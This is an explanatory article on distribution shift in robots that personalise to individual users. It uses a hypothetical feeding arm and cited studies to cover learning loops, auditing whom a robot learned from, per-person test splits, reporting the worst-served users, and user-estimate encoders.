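# Distribution shift in deployed robots that adapt to individual users

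## What an adapting robot is and what changes when its users change

An adapting robot keeps changing its behaviour after release, using data from the people it serves. A powered exoskeleton may shift the timing of its push as it records more of one wearer's steps. A tutoring robot may reorder its lessons after a child's wrong answers, and a home robot may start putting the cups where one household keeps moving them. The methods come from machine learning, as does the central difficulty, distribution shift, which occurs when a learned system receives data unlike the data it learned from. A new room or a worn motor can cause this shift in any robot. Adapting robots also face shift from their users, who differ from one another, change over the years, and alter the robot's behaviour as they use it.

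The *policy* is the learned function that chooses the robot's action in each situation. The *training group* is the people whose data shaped the policy before release. *User shift* is the difference between that group and the people who use the robot after release.

A hypothetical robotic arm feeds people who cannot feed themselves. Its makers trained it with eight people, all of whom leaned towards the spoon when they wanted food and sat still when they had finished. The resulting policy holds the spoon a short way from the lips, completes the bite if the person leans, and withdraws the spoon after three seconds without movement. This works well for all eight. But when the arm is given to a person whose paralysis prevents leaning, it withdraws the spoon even though the person is still hungry.

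### Settings, reactions, and a lasting model of one person

*Adaptation* is any change in the robot's behaviour during operation that is based on data from a particular person. Some other changes look like adaptation from the outside. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by who starts the change, how the robot carries it out, and its scope.

In Andriella and colleagues' terms, a carer who turns the arm's speed down to "slow" has customised it. The carer picks a value from a fixed set, and it stays the same until someone changes it. A robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room is reacting to context. It needs no record of who is in the room, and its rule often comes from data on a whole population and reflects that population's average user. They say personalisation requires a lasting model of one individual, which the robot infers from that individual's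 behaviour and keeps revising. For example, the arm personalises when it approaches from the left because this person has taken food more easily from that side all week.

Papers use these terms differently. Andriella and colleagues use "adaptation" only for reacting to context, so a robot described as adaptive may store nothing about any individual. Their "personalisation" is close to adaptation as defined above, but the match is not perfect. When a policy update incorporates a person's corrections, the robot may have no recognisable model of that person, only changed network parameters. This still counts as adaptation, because the robot's behaviour now depends on that person's data.

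Andriella and colleagues place the three on a continuum, and one robot can do all of them during a single meal. For someone who has to approve the robot, the useful difference is what they can examine in advance. They can try every value on a settings menu and stage the noisy room, but they cannot inspect a model of a person who has not yet used the robot, because the data for it do not exist.

### The learning loop

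Two clocks run in a robot that keeps learning. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve after deployment, describe a fast inner loop of milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts and nothing it has learned changes, and a slow outer loop of hours to months, in which accumulated experience produces an update. Write $\pi_k$ for the policy after $k$ updates and $u_k$ for the person who is using the robot at that point. Then

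$$D_k \sim P(\pi_k, u_k), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \mathrm{Update}(\pi_k, D_k, B_k).$$

In the first formula, $P(\pi_k, u_k)$ is the distribution of what happens when this person interacts with a robot running this policy, and $D_k$ is the sample of it that the robot records. The second formula gives the next policy, based on those data and $B_k$, the *replay buffer* of earlier data that the robot mixes into each new training update. Because $P$ depends on both the policy and the person, the distribution of the data changes when the person changes, and also when the policy changes but the person stays the same.

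Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, built a small simulation of an adapting robot, with scripted users in place of people. A base policy $\pi_0$ learned a delivery task by imitating 200 demonstrations. Users then took turns correcting the robot. In each session, one user watched it make 10 attempts and intervened when it did something they disliked, and the robot recorded what it should have done instead. After each session, the policy trained for another 200 steps. Half of each training batch came from that session's corrections, a quarter from the corrections of all earlier sessions, and a quarter from the original demonstrations. Each user's corrections therefore stayed in the training data for every later update. Before any user had corrected it, the base policy succeeded in 52% to 100% of deliveries, depending on the random seed.

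An update can also leave the policy unchanged and change only a *user estimate*. This is the robot's internal summary of the current person, which it infers from their behaviour and feeds to the policy. The action is then $a = \pi(x, z)$, where $x$ is the situation and $z$ is the estimate, so the robot behaves differently with two people while $\pi$ stays the same.

Many robots never run the slow loop. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most humanoid systems learn before release and keep the same policy afterwards. Such a robot can still make mistakes with a new person, but those mistakes will not change over time.

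### Performance is an average over people

When a maker reports that a robot succeeds 95% of the time, the figure is an average, and it depends on who was in the room. Divide the possible users into kinds $g$, let $J_g(\pi)$ be the policy's performance with people of that kind, and let $w_g$ be the share of use that they account for. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_g w_g \, J_g(\pi), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

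Suppose the feeding arm completes 95% of wanted bites for people who can lean and 20% for people who cannot. Its eight teachers can all lean, so it scores 95% when tested on them. It would score 87.5% in a ward where one resident in ten cannot lean, and 57.5% in a ward where half cannot. The robot is the same in both wards, and its score differs only because the share of residents who can lean differs.

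Zhang (2020), in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift*, notes that several approaches to the problem assume either that familiar groups turn up in new proportions or that groups turn up that training never included. The first case is milder. If the maker has measured $J_g$ for each group, anyone can recompute the average using the shares in their own ward. For a new group, there is no $J_g$ to use. People who cannot lean had a share of zero among the eight, so the 20% would appear nowhere in the maker's records, and nothing during training would have pushed it upwards. For an individual resident who cannot lean, that group's share is 1, so the average over everybody else is very little guide to how well the robot will work for them.

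### Three kinds of shift

User shift can reach the robot by different routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest kind of shift is a change in the inputs, known in machine learning as covariate shift. The new user has a longer reach, a hoarser voice or a slower pace than anyone in the training group, but the right response to a given input stays the same. For example, a feeding arm trained on faces at one height receives unfamiliar camera images when it serves someone in a low wheelchair, even though the right way to offer a bite hasn't changed. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) ranks covariate shift as the most common form in practice. More varied training data helps directly, because what the robot learns from one user in a low wheelchair applies to the next.

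Distribution shift is harder to handle when the input is familiar but the correct action differs from person to person. Zhang gives the example of a looped handwritten character that could be a "2" or a double-storey "a". A model that relies on its training data reads it as "2", but if the writer's other 2s have no loops, "a" is the better reading. The feeding arm has the same problem with stillness, which meant "no more" for eight people but means nothing for the ninth. Collecting data from another thousand meals with the eight would only reinforce a rule that is wrong for the ninth.

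Other evidence about the same person resolves the ambiguity. In Zhang's experiments, models trained to use a writer's other characters switched to "a" when given enough unlabelled examples that included other 2s and a's. This method works only if the person's other behaviour carries the information and the robot records it. If the resident opens their mouth when hungry but the arm tracks only the position of the head, more observation will not help. At the first meal, the arm has hardly any evidence of either sort. Andriella and colleagues warn that a system with little or no history can fall back on stereotyped assumptions, which for the arm means the habits of eight people who lean.

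The remaining source of shift is the robot's own behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. In the paper, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. It corresponds to $P(\pi, u)$ in the loop above, with the person held fixed. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. The paper shows that a stable model need not be the one that performs best once deployed.

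The feeding arm can get stuck at such a point. Suppose it retrains every night to predict from a few seconds of movement whether the resident will take a bite. The resident would take nine of every ten bites if the spoon came all the way. But the arm predicts no bite and withdraws whenever the resident is still, so the log always shows stillness followed by no bite. The prediction looks perfect, and retraining changes nothing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning algorithm whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight converges to stability, whatever the distribution map. A supervisor who sees the nightly updates shrink to nothing can therefore tell that the loop has settled, but not whether it settled on good behaviour.

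Similar loops occur in predictive policing, recommendation, and language models that train on generated text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews work that reports that fresh or accumulated real data can keep the language models from degenerating. For the arm, data would count as fresh only if something other than the current policy had chosen when the spoon advances, such as a carer guiding it by hand for a few meals.

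This kind of shift is more a cause than a separate form, because the robot's behaviour can change both the inputs it sees and the right answer, as when a person learns to hold still because moving makes the arm jerk. The little evidence available suggests that how much this matters in practice varies. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) tests household robots that act before anyone asks, and measures how many of the user's actions they save. In one condition the robot only watched until the final five days, so its training data contained none of its own actions; in the other it acted from the start. Acting from the start reduced the net savings of two methods by 7.6% and 5.3%. A third method, designed for continual learning, did better with the data affected by the robot's actions. These results come from a single scripted user, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its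 size. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the dependence was also small when users took full control. The presence of one user changed where and why the others intervened, but not how often. The dependence changes considerably with the way people correct the robot.

### Misgeneralisation and drift

*Misgeneralisation* is competent behaviour that follows a rule which held for the training group but is wrong for the new person. The feeding arm's first meal with the resident is a pure example. The arm moves as its makers intended, without fumbling or spilling. This makes the fault hard to see, because an alarm for jerky motion or dropped food would not go off, and a visitor might conclude that the resident is not hungry.

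*Drift* is gradual change in either the policy or the person, and the two should be distinguished. The policy drifts when successive updates gradually change it. For example, a carer may tire of the arm withdrawing the spoon whenever the resident goes still, and push it forward each time. The arm learns from this, and after some weeks it advances readily. This is an improvement until the resident goes still because they have had enough, and the arm keeps offering the spoon. The person drifts when their body or wishes change. A resident who used to open their mouth wide may lose strength over a year, until the arm no longer recognises the opening. In that case the policy may still be as good as it was for the resident's earlier abilities.

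One way to distinguish misgeneralisation, policy drift and drift in the person is to switch off the robot's updates. Misgeneralisation then stays the same, policy drift stops, and the person keeps changing while the robot no longer adapts. This check may not distinguish changes in the person from changes in the robot's hardware. Nguyen and colleagues list sensor drift and hardware wear among the changes that robots undergo after deployment, and a camera that slowly loses focus can look much like a resident whose mouth opens less.

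The distinction determines when a fault could have been caught. The arm's wrong rule about stillness existed on the day of release, and a single test meal with a person who cannot lean would have exposed it. The spoon's over-eager movement developed only later, over several weeks of meals with a particular carer. Each kind of fault can also contribute to the other. Andriella and colleagues write that errors and premature generalisations can become entrenched when a user model is built, and that keeping old data indefinitely can leave a robot adapted to the person as they used to be.

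### Adapting robots in late 2026

Most robots at work today do not adapt to individual users. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, most of them single-purpose machines that repeat one task. Humanoids are far fewer, but their shipments are growing fast, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026. The paper describes the humanoids meant for tidying homes as still prototypes. Its figures do not count robots that adapt to one person separately.

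In *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*, Yang, Vindolet and colleagues (2023) tabulate ten projects from 2012 to 2022 in which robots adapted to individual users. One robot delivered snacks and chatted about each customer's past orders, another reordered English lessons according to a model of each pupil's skills, and a third set the difficulty of games for children with autism. The projects were studies rather than products, and most reported gains such as more engagement or better learning. Yang and colleagues observe that few researchers had looked closely for harm.

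The newest home robots still depend on remote human operators. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoids to clean homes for $30 an hour. *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (CBS News, 2026) describes the service as a pilot open to 1,000 households. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI, and decides when to let it do a task alone and when to take over. The company's chief executive, Alex Koch, says that today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid.

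NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from 1X, is a similar case. In spring 2026, 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described NEO as on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Notebookcheck noted that 1X had not specified which functions would run without human help at launch. Owners can book a remote operator from 1X for a chore NEO does not know, and The Robot Report says the robot learns from the session.

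Under that arrangement, the data from a session depend on the operator as well as the policy and the household. They include the operator's way of folding a towel as well as the family's towels. 1X also says that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, which sounds more like one policy improving for all customers than a robot adapting to a single home. If so, one household's session could change how the robot behaves in another.

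## Finding out whom the robot learned from and how it serves other people

A buyer who sees only the feeding arm's 95% success rate cannot know that all eight people behind it could lean towards the spoon. To find this out before a resident goes hungry, someone has to audit the robot. The auditor lists the people in the data and compares them with the people who will use the robot. The auditor then tests the robot on people it has not learned from, and reports how it does for the worst-served of them beside the average.

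### Listing the people in the data

The list should include everyone whose behaviour shaped the policy, in whatever role. One person may have steered the robot through its demonstrations while another played the person it serves, and someone else may have decided whether each attempt succeeded. A habit of any of them can end up in the robot's behaviour. For each person the auditor records body, ability, age, language, culture and experience with robots, and then does the same for the intended users. For the hypothetical feeding arm, the result might look like this:

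| | Eight people in the training group | Forty residents who will use the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Body | All sit upright at about the same height | Six use low or reclined wheelchairs |
| Ability | All can lean and turn their heads | Four cannot lean |
| Age | 24 to 41 | 58 to 93 |
| Language | All speak English | Five speak mainly Polish |
| Culture | All start eating at once | Several say grace first |
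| Experience with robots | All had used the arm for weeks | None |

An auditor can use the ability row to spot the problem with leaning before anyone has missed a meal. The culture row shows a similar problem, because a resident who says grace may sit still for more than three seconds, and the arm will withdraw the spoon. Some differences won't matter. Language, for example, probably makes no difference to an arm that takes no spoken commands. The auditor can use mismatches to decide whom to test first, but can infer much less from a match, since two people of the same age and build can eat quite differently.

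Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, propose a longer list for research on people and robots. It adds sex and gender, race and ethnicity, sexuality and family configuration, ideology, and technical expertise. Some of these seem to have little to do with using a spoon, but family configuration could matter for a home robot trained only in households of two parents and their children. The physical characteristics they mention include hand size, handedness, gait and hairstyle. They leave out social class because it is hard to separate from age, education and household size.

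Many developers could not fill in the left-hand column today. For *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,362 hours of video from 2,087 people doing manual tasks, as training data for robots. The episode table gives each recording a code for the person, lab, task and scene, but has no column for age, hand size or disability. A developer can use the codes to keep one person's recordings apart from another's, but would need more information to find out which kinds of people are missing.

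### Who usually takes part

If nobody recorded whom a robot learned from, a reasonable first guess is that they resembled the people researchers usually recruit. Seaborn and colleagues reviewed 827 studies, in 749 papers, from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. Participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. The researchers also found gaps in sampling and reporting on age, disability, body type and other characteristics.

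More recent work looks similar. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) reviews studies that put people in virtual or augmented reality with a robot. The participants' median ages were typical of students, and nearly a third of the reports on participants lacked details such as sex, education, origin or age. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), 54 people worked with a robot that made mistakes in a laboratory at the University of Melbourne. They were 18 to 39 years old, mostly students or university staff, and all had advanced or proficient English. But none had worked with a robot before, so in that respect they resemble future owners of home robots more than a robotics lab's staff would.

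Researchers can recruit differently. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recruited 18 people aged 74 to 90 at an independent living community and ran the tests in an empty apartment there. Only two participants reported any experience with autonomous robots.

All these people were study participants and may never have contributed a training example. The people who supply training data can be an even narrower group. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, recorded 10,563 episodes in which a two-armed robot works with or beside a person. About ten people, all full-time employees of one institution, supplied every episode.

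### Why people count for more than hours

A maker may answer doubts about a small group by pointing to the volume of data. Suppose the feeding arm's eight people contributed 10,000 recorded episodes, and the maker uses them to estimate how often the arm succeeds. Episodes with the same person resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an episode with somebody new. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If $k$ people contribute $m$ episodes each, and $r$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes with the same person, the data are worth

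$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent episodes. The correlation is 0 if people do not differ in how well the robot serves them, and 1 if every episode with a given person ends the same way. With 8 people, 1,250 episodes each and $r = 0.3$, the denominator is about 376, and the 10,000 episodes carry about as much information on average success as 27 independent ones. The same number of episodes from 80 people would be worth about 262.

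The reason is clearest from the variance of the average. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single outcome. A share $r$ of it comes from differences between people and the rest from chance within each person's episodes, so the average $\bar{y}$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{r}{k} + \frac{1-r}{km}\right].$$

More episodes per person shrink only the second term. However many episodes the eight people contribute, their data cannot be equivalent to more than $k/r$, or 26.7, independent episodes. Ten episodes from each person would already be equivalent to 21.6, so the other 9,920 add about five. One episode from each of 80 people would be equivalent to 80 independent episodes.

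If the arm succeeded in 80% of the episodes, treating all 10,000 as independent would give a 95% margin of error of less than one percentage point. Accounting for the design effect raises the margin to about 15 points.

This result depends heavily on $r$, and 0.3 is only an assumption. With an average success rate of 80%, an $r$ of 0.3 means that individual people's success rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points. If that spread were only 9 points, $r$ would be 0.05 and the 10,000 episodes would give as much information as about 158 independent ones. A maker can estimate $r$ from each person's success rate, though an estimate from eight people will be rough. The formula also assumes that the eight are a random sample of the people the arm will serve. If they all work down the corridor from the robot, the average may be wrong by more than the margin of error, which covers only sampling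 noise.

The calculation applies to measuring success. It applies less strictly to training, since the arm may still learn to spill less from extra meals with the same eight people.

What a study counts can also change its conclusion. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran an online game in which a listener read one request for help from a stranded robot and tried to carry it out. Listeners were called "experts" if they were shown the part labels, room names or control keys that the task called for, and "novices" if they were not, regardless of what they already knew. Experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in 47.9%.

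Ekpo and colleagues then asked how likely a gap this large would be if the information made no difference. When they compared results request by request, using the 321 requests that both kinds of listener had received, the probability was below 0.0001. It was 0.0106 in a test that kept each listener's trials together, and 0.0759 when each listener counted once, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The last test ignores which requests each listener got, so it may be too strict, and the experts' advantage is probably real. But a maker who quoted only the first figure would greatly overstate the certainty, given the number of listeners.

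### Splitting the data by person

A *held-out-person test* uses only people who contributed no training data. It is more convenient to shuffle all the episodes and set aside a tenth of them for testing, but Monday's lunch with one person may then be in the training data and Tuesday's lunch with the same person in the test. The arm scores higher for having learned how that person leans. Its score predicts how well it will do at further meals with the same eight people, but is likely to be too high for a new resident.

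Exoskeleton researchers have good reason to split their data by person, because healthy volunteers can walk for much longer than patients. *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (Weigend, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates ankle torque from motion sensors on the leg, so that an exoskeleton can add torque in proportion. The team trained the model on 12,710 strides from six healthy people with an average age of 29, then continued training it on 1,334 strides from four male stroke survivors, who had an average age of 55 and a weaker left side. In each round of the test, they left one survivor out of this second stage and measured how well the model did on him.

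The measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average torque. It averaged 0.74 with the healthy walkers' data and 0.65 without. Those figures come from a version of the model that also learned to recognise when the foot was on the ground. A simpler version, which learned torque alone, gained almost nothing from the healthy data (0.66 with it, 0.65 without). The better model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the four survivors, which is larger than the 0.09 gain from the healthy data. Weigend and colleagues also compared four versions on the same four people and reported the best, so 0.74 may be slightly too high.

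In a live trial, one stroke survivor wearing a safety harness walked 159 strides in the exoskeleton, and $R^2$ was 0.63. The model timed the torque peaks to within about 2% of a stride but estimated the strength of the push-off less accurately.

These results support adding healthy people's data to patients' data. They do not show how well a robot trained only on healthy people would work for a patient, because all four versions were also trained on stroke survivors' data. Such a robot may work poorly, because the healthy group walked at 0.6 to 1.4 metres per second, while the survivors' slow walking speed averaged 0.5.

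Data from the healthy walkers also influenced the design. To save computation, the team dropped the acceleration signals, because scrambling them had worsened estimates for the six healthy people the least. Weigend and colleagues think these signals mattered little because steady walking on a treadmill is so regular. Walking after a stroke is much less regular. The test scores reflect any resulting loss of accuracy for the stroke survivors, but don't show how large it was. Auditors should therefore check whose data informed each design decision, as well as whose data was used in the final training run.

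With more people, a team can check how much its results depend on who is in the test group. In *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance*, Ou, Peng and Zhang (2026) used recordings of 50 stroke survivors to train and test an exoskeleton policy in simulation. They randomly split the 50 people into equal training and test halves, and repeated the split five times. The policy's mean squared error was about 18 on one set of test subjects and averaged 11.9 over the repeated splits. In both cases, its error was about 3 lower than that of a policy trained from scratch. One explanation is that the size of the error depends heavily on who is in the test half, while the ranking of the two methods does not. If so, a single split may be enough to choose between methods but not to promise a patient a particular level of accuracy.

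The target in this test also came from other people. Ou and colleagues paired each survivor at random with a healthy person and scored the policy on how closely it reproduced that person's walk. They say that in real rehabilitation a clinician should choose or adjust the target. An auditor who saw only this score would not know whether the patient could walk that way safely.

Simulated people, such as the unfamiliar users in tests of the adaptation method PALM, can inexpensively widen the range of users in a test, but they differ only in ways that a programmer thought of. A release test needs more real people if it has to rule out rarer failures.

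### Reporting the worst-served people

A test on new people can still hide a failure if the report gives only an average. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Adaptation Across Users and Tasks for Exoskeletons via Meta-Learning*, tested an elbow exoskeleton on five people who had never used it. Their average age was 26, they were 170 to 185 cm tall, and they weighed 50 to 80 kg. On average across the five, muscle activity fell by 54% when they made a hand gesture and by 37% when they lifted a dumbbell.

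Those averages don't show whether everyone benefited. A mean reduction of 40% could come from five people at 40%, or from four at 50% and one at zero. Ma and colleagues also report that the exoskeleton followed its planned movement closely, but this shows only that the motor carried out the model's prediction, which could still suit one wearer badly. When the team compared what the model had learned about each person, most were clearly distinguishable, so individual results would have been worth publishing.

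Before the exoskeleton could adapt, each user in the test also had to perform the task without its help. The five participants were healthy adults who could do this. The requirement would have excluded from the average anyone who needs the exoskeleton because they cannot lift the dumbbell.

Ekpo and colleagues compared two policies for choosing a robot's request from the 321 available, and reported results separately for experts and novices. With a policy based only on the task, the requests worked for 87.5% of experts and 25% of novices. With a policy that also used a general model of what helps listeners succeed, they worked for 62.5% of each group. With equal numbers of experts and novices, the overall averages would be 56% and 62.5%, which would make the policies look almost the same even though novices did much better with the second.

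The policy that treated both groups equally did so partly by serving experts worse, so reporting only the gap between groups would also be misleading. Its scores for the two groups were equal, but experts and novices succeeded in different sets of five scenes. The comparison covers only eight scenes, with one request per scene from each policy, so a single scene moves a score by 12.5 points. Ekpo and colleagues do not claim that either policy is reliably better.

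The gap between experts and novices depended on how the requests were worded. In the repair task, a request could name the two parts to connect, describe how they looked, or do both. Requests that used only names succeeded with 88.9% of experts and 7.3% of novices. Requests that did both succeeded with 57.9% of novices, and experts did no worse. Real newcomers might struggle more than these novices did, because 65% of the participants who gave a field of work or study were in computing, engineering or robotics.

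The lowest score in a group tends to understate how well the robot serves that person. Suppose a feeding arm has an 80% chance of success on every attempt with each of eight people, and the auditor watches 20 attempts per person. The lowest of the eight scores will average about 67% by chance alone. The auditor should therefore run fresh attempts with whoever scored lowest. If the score stays low, the arm probably has a problem with that person, and the auditor should then look for others like them.

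### Whether a more varied group helps

Recruiting people takes effort, and a project often has a fixed number of recording hours. EgoVerse includes an experiment on how many people to divide those hours among. One lab recorded 16 people folding T-shirts and placing cups on saucers while camera glasses tracked their hands. Punamiya and colleagues trained models to predict these hand movements, each from two hours of recordings in one room. The two hours came from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, so each person's share fell from 120 minutes to 7.5. The researchers then tested every model on a seventeenth person.

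In the folding task, the error fell with each increase in the number of people. In the cup-and-saucer task, the error varied unevenly when there were few people but fell at larger numbers. When the team spread eight hours over eight rooms and increased the number of people from 4 to 12, the error fell in both tasks.

However, in tests that combined new people with new rooms, cup-and-saucer models using four hours of data did slightly better with 4 people than with 8. Punamiya and colleagues suggest that in such a constrained task, extra variety in how people move can add more noise than useful coverage. The benefit of extra people also shrank as the number of rooms grew.

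This is the most direct evidence that, for the same number of hours, data from more people is better, but it is limited. The one-room test used 7.5 minutes of data from one new person, so it is a single observation of how well the models carry over. No robot moved in any of these comparisons, so a lower error in predicting hands may not mean that a robot would drop fewer cups.

In EgoVerse's separate experiments with robots, adding human recordings improved performance by up to 30% in most cases, but one robot got worse at packing groceries. The likely reason is that people opened the bag with both hands before filling it, whereas this robot had learned to prop it open with one gripper and fill it with the other. Data from more people may not help a robot that has to do the task differently.

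HABIT offers some evidence that training on a small group of people need not greatly reduce a robot's performance with new people. Song and colleagues recorded only about ten people, but deliberately varied their clothing colours, movement speeds and body types. They then tested a model trained on these data in six tasks, with 20 trials per task in each condition. The model succeeded in 75.8% of trials with a familiar person in familiar clothes, 65.0% when the same person wore colours absent from the training data, and 64.2% with new people of different builds. The three builds in the test were 162 cm and 57 kg, 180 cm and 77 kg, and 170 cm and 120 kg.

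Song and colleagues call these losses modest, which is fair for a robot meeting strangers, especially since Seaborn and colleagues knew of no work in 2023 on how body size and shape affect interaction with robots. But failures rose by about half, from 24 to 36 per hundred trials. With 120 trials per condition, the drop in success is close to the limit of what chance could produce, so the true loss might be much smaller or larger. A new shirt lowered the success rate almost as much as a new body did, which suggests that part of the problem is unfamiliar appearance in general. Each task had only two new people, and the test varied their build but not their age or ability.

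Most of the additional failures were ordinary, such as a slipped grasp. The robot still gave way when someone reached into its space. The main exception was pointing tasks, where the robot misread gestures more often when the person's build was new to it. The feeding arm has the same weakness because it also relies on a signal from the person's body.

Deliberately changing the demonstrations fixed two of the project's early failures. At first, the person pointed as soon as the instruction had been given, and the robot learned to start moving before any gesture appeared. Song and colleagues then made people wait a random time, up to 30 seconds, before pointing, and the new policy waited for the gesture even when it came four minutes later. In another early version, the people steering the robot paused when a human arm approached, and the trained robot often collided with the arm. Once they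 pulled the robot back instead, it learned to get out of the way.

In both cases the team could fix the habit because it had seen the robot fail, but other habits remained. In one task, everyone in the recordings pointed to the container where the robot should put some bread. When Song and colleagues ran that policy with nobody present, the robot waited for someone to point, although the instruction already named the container. It would presumably also wait for a person who cannot point. The team fixed this by adding demonstrations in which the robot followed the instruction and nobody pointed.

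## Choosing how the robot adapts to one person

If the next resident on a ward differs from the training group in a way nobody has noticed, the feeding arm has to adjust during use. There are four main ways to build an arm that can do this.

Let $\pi_w$ be a policy with weights $w$, the numbers that training adjusts. The arm can keep $w$ fixed and give the policy a user estimate inferred from the resident's recent movements. It can *fine-tune* the policy, continuing the training on this resident's data so that $w$ changes. It can keep $w$ fixed and load a small add-on for whoever is in the chair. Or it can store written notes about the resident, which a language model uses to decide what the policy should do next. Depending on the method, the resident may have to provide anything from a few seconds of ordinary movement to hundreds of answers about which spoon movement is better.

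### Inferring a user estimate

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), a method in which the robot infers an estimate of the person from movement alone. Its encoder is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. It compresses the last few moments of interaction, including how the person moved, into four numbers, the estimate $z$. The policy picks an action from the current observation and $z$. In the experiments the encoder read only four time steps at once, so the estimate always reflects recent interaction and the robot keeps no lasting record of the person.

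During training, a second network called the decoder tries to predict the person's next movement from $z$. The encoder and decoder learn together by reducing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert D_\phi(z) - a^{H}_{t+1}\rVert^2 + c_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(E_\theta(z;\tau_{1:t})\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(z)\big)$$

Here $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $D_\phi$ the decoder, $\tau_{1:t}$ the interaction so far and $a^H_{t+1}$ the person's next movement. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second term, weighted by $c_{\text{KL}}$, is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how far the encoder's output is from a normal distribution. The second term keeps the estimates in one compact region, where people who behave alike are close together.

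The policy learns at the same time, from a reward and by imitating expert robots that were given each simulated person's hidden needs. With a real resident, the robot has neither a reward nor an expert. But the loss above requires only observations and movements, so the robot can record a new person for a few minutes and keep training the encoder and decoder, while the policy's weights stay fixed.

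He and colleagues tested PALM on simulated people. In the simplest task, a two-jointed arm helps a person, represented as a point on a plane, reach a target that only the person knows. When the arm makes contact, the person pushes at right angles to the target's direction, so the push reveals the target. The 36 training people had targets spread over three quarters of a circle, and the 12 test people had targets in the remaining quarter.

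PALM scored 0.72 with familiar people and 0.38 with unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is the reward of an ideal robot. A plain recurrent network, trained without a prediction task, fell from 0.62 to 0.27. PALM kept 53% of its score, while the plain network kept 44%. Each method's score with unfamiliar people varied by about 0.1 between training runs, and there were only three runs, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. PALM also outscored the plain network with unfamiliar people in all three versions of an itch-scratching task, which makes the advantage more credible.

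The plain network did slightly better than PALM with familiar people (0.79 against 0.75) but much worse with unfamiliar people (0.25 against 0.48), so a maker who had tested only on the training group would have wrongly picked the plain network.

Tuning on the new person added little. It took about 150 seconds of interaction and at most five training steps. The reaching score rose from 0.38 to 0.43, and the itch-scratching scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03. According to He and colleagues, PALM works best with people similar to those it trained on and has no safe behaviour to fall back on with someone very different. They name the training population as PALM's major limitation, because they had no systematic way to generate varied and realistic people.

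Later projects, including *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), have worked on that population. *Assistax* provides a simulator with 630 artificial partners per task, who differ in disability and in the force, speed and number of contacts they prefer. In a deliberately hard test, a robot trained with the five partners who cared most about speed and then met the other 625. It performed clearly worse with them, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to new preferences. The drop shrank considerably when the robot trained with more partners, or with partners drawn evenly from the whole population. The robot used ordinary reinforcement learning without PALM's encoder, but it received each partner's preferences as part of its input. It therefore seems to have trouble acting on unfamiliar preferences, which a better encoder alone might not fix.

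*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) varies the simulated person in another way, using a new random code for each episode to change the timing, posture and style of the person's movements. But the simulated person is not meant to respond realistically to arbitrary, unusual robot behaviour, and the researchers filter such episodes out of the training demonstrations. The robot therefore gets little practice at recovering after it startles someone with an odd movement.

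### How an encoder misplaces a new person

An encoder returns an estimate for every user, even when its training provides no basis for one. If the feeding arm used PALM, the encoder would map hunger and having finished to different regions, because the eight people who trained it leaned when hungry and sat still when finished. The resident who cannot lean sits still even when hungry. The encoder would therefore return an estimate from the "finished" region, and the policy would withdraw the spoon, as it learned to do for people who had finished.

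The encoder also outputs a spread around each estimate, but a supervisor can't rely on it as a measure of doubt. The encoder learned how wide to make the spread from the same eight people, and stillness was never ambiguous among them, so the spread can be narrow for the resident too. The Kullback-Leibler term may make strangers even harder to spot, because it pulls the estimates into a compact cloud, with less empty space where an unusual one would stand out.

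Tuning would not help this resident. The decoder correctly predicts that the resident will stay still, so the prediction error is close to zero and the encoder has almost nothing to correct, even though the arm is withdrawing food from a hungry person. To do better, the arm would have to track something else, such as the mouth.

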